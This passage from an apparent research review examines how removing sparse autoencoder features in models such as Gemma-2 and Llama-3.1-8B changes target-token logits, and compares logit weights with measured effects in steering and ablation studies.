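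They removed each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and averaged the change in the target token's logit. For comparison, they removed random features from the same SAE whose average activations were within a factor of two of the tested feature's. Unlike Liu and Deng's ablations, this test matched activations and checked whether the logit fell, as the profile predicts, rather than only whether it changed.

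It went down significantly more than for the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers. The table gives the number of significant layers, the median change for each group, and the share of single-token features whose removal left the target's logit-lens rank at the same layer within twice its original value.

| Model and SAE family | Significant layers | Single-token features | Comparison features | Rank kept |
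|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 | 98% |
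| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 | 96% |

The direction of the effect is reliable, but outside Llama-3.1-8B its typical size is tiny. A change of −0.0055 lowers a token's odds by about half a percent. Liu and Deng's median changes in the same model, Gemma-2-9B, were at least a hundred times as large. The two results can both be right, but only Cho and colleagues' result describes ordinary text, because they averaged over every position where a feature was active, whereas Liu and Deng measured features with coherent profiles at their peak activations.

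The test also measures an odd output. A feature for "ice" fires mainly on the word "ice", and the experiment measures whether the model then predicts "ice" again as the *next* word, which it rarely should. A drop in that logit confirms the sign of the profile but doesn't show that the feature matters for any likely prediction. The effect also varies with the kind of word. Removing the feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of ordinary noun features.

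In the Gemma-2 models, the effect on the target token is larger in later layers. With Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, the average change is −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Removing early features disrupts the logit-lens readings of the layers that follow 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing late features does. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features act mainly through later layers and late features act on the output directly. But the trend reverses in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average change is −1.83 in layer 1, −0.99 in layer 16 and −0.11 in layer 30.

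They also found that, for 96% to 98% of Llama Scope features, removing the feature barely changes the target's rank in the same layer's logit lens. They interpret this as redundancy, with other features compensating for the loss. But no computation takes place between the removal and the logit lens reading, so other features can't have responded. At least in Llama-3.1-8B, untied embeddings offer a simpler explanation. If the decoder vector matches the token's input embedding but not its unembedding vector, removing the feature hardly affects the logit lens. The large drop in the final logit would then come mostly through later layers, whose effects the feature's logit weights don't include.

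Within one model, the effect of removing a feature can depend on which SAE it comes from. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the Gemma Scope feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowers that token's logit by 0.38, while removing its BatchTopK counterpart lowers it by 2.72. The effect can also vary with sparsity. For SAEs on layer 1 that keep a fixed number of active features, the average drop is 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100, presumably because each feature carries less of the token's representation when more are active. A researcher can use a readable profile to choose which token to test, but can't infer the size of the effect from the token alone.

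### Tests beyond selected features

A few experiments have compared a vector's link to a token with the measured effect over many cases. The clearest positive result comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), which studied steering vectors made without SAEs. Each vector is the average residual vector on prompts with a chosen answer, such as "France", minus the average on prompts with other answers. Billa normalised the vector and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as one would to get a feature's logit weights. In three models, the resulting score for the target token had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the change in that token's probability under steering.

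In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards facts worked in late layers but had no effect in middle layers, where the logit lens never gave the right answer. Billa suggests that SAE features might succeed in such layers. The low output scores in those layers don't support this, although a feature could still steer the model towards tokens that aren't on its list. The correlations also may not carry over to SAE features, because Billa built each vector to represent a known answer, while the top tokens of an arbitrary feature may be accidental.

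For SAE features, a small test by Cho and colleagues found no such relationship. As an extra control, they removed 2,950 Gemma-2-2B features that were not single-token features but had decoder vectors as close as possible to the target embeddings. The correlation between this closeness and the change in the target's logit was −0.024, indistinguishable from zero. In a model with tied embeddings, this closeness is nearly the logit weight with the vectors' lengths ignored. But the test could easily have missed a real relationship, because most of these features had almost no effect on the target and the calculation ignored their activations. The low output scores that *Query Lens* found for logit weights are a better guide to unselected features.

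The experiments so far cover one token or a short list. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured changes across the model's logits and asked whether removing a feature has the same effect in different texts. If only the direct path mattered, the vector of logit changes would be a multiple of the feature's logit weights in every text, so the text could change the vector's length but not its direction. Any variation in direction must come from later layers or from the change in normalisation.

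The researchers tested SAEs of three types, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without each feature. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the original activation would have included reconstruction error in the measured effect. Few features had effects that all lay along a single direction. The researchers chose some features because they helped the model recall which country a city is in. The effects of these features were more often confined to a few directions, but usually to several rather than one.

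Logit weights could still predict the effects on the top tokens, because a feature could lower the logits of the same few tokens every time while its effects on the rest of the vocabulary vary. The result also comes from layer 12, in the middle of the model, where output scores are low, and from features taken from particular tasks rather than a random sample.

The effects were least consistent for features that support operations on the prompt. In one task, the prompt gives a random string of words, such as "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged", then repeats the first five, and the model has to predict "enlarged". Hoang and colleagues found only four or five features per SAE associated with this copying. A feature that helps the model copy should promote "enlarged" in this prompt and a different word in another, so no fixed list of promoted tokens could predict its effect.
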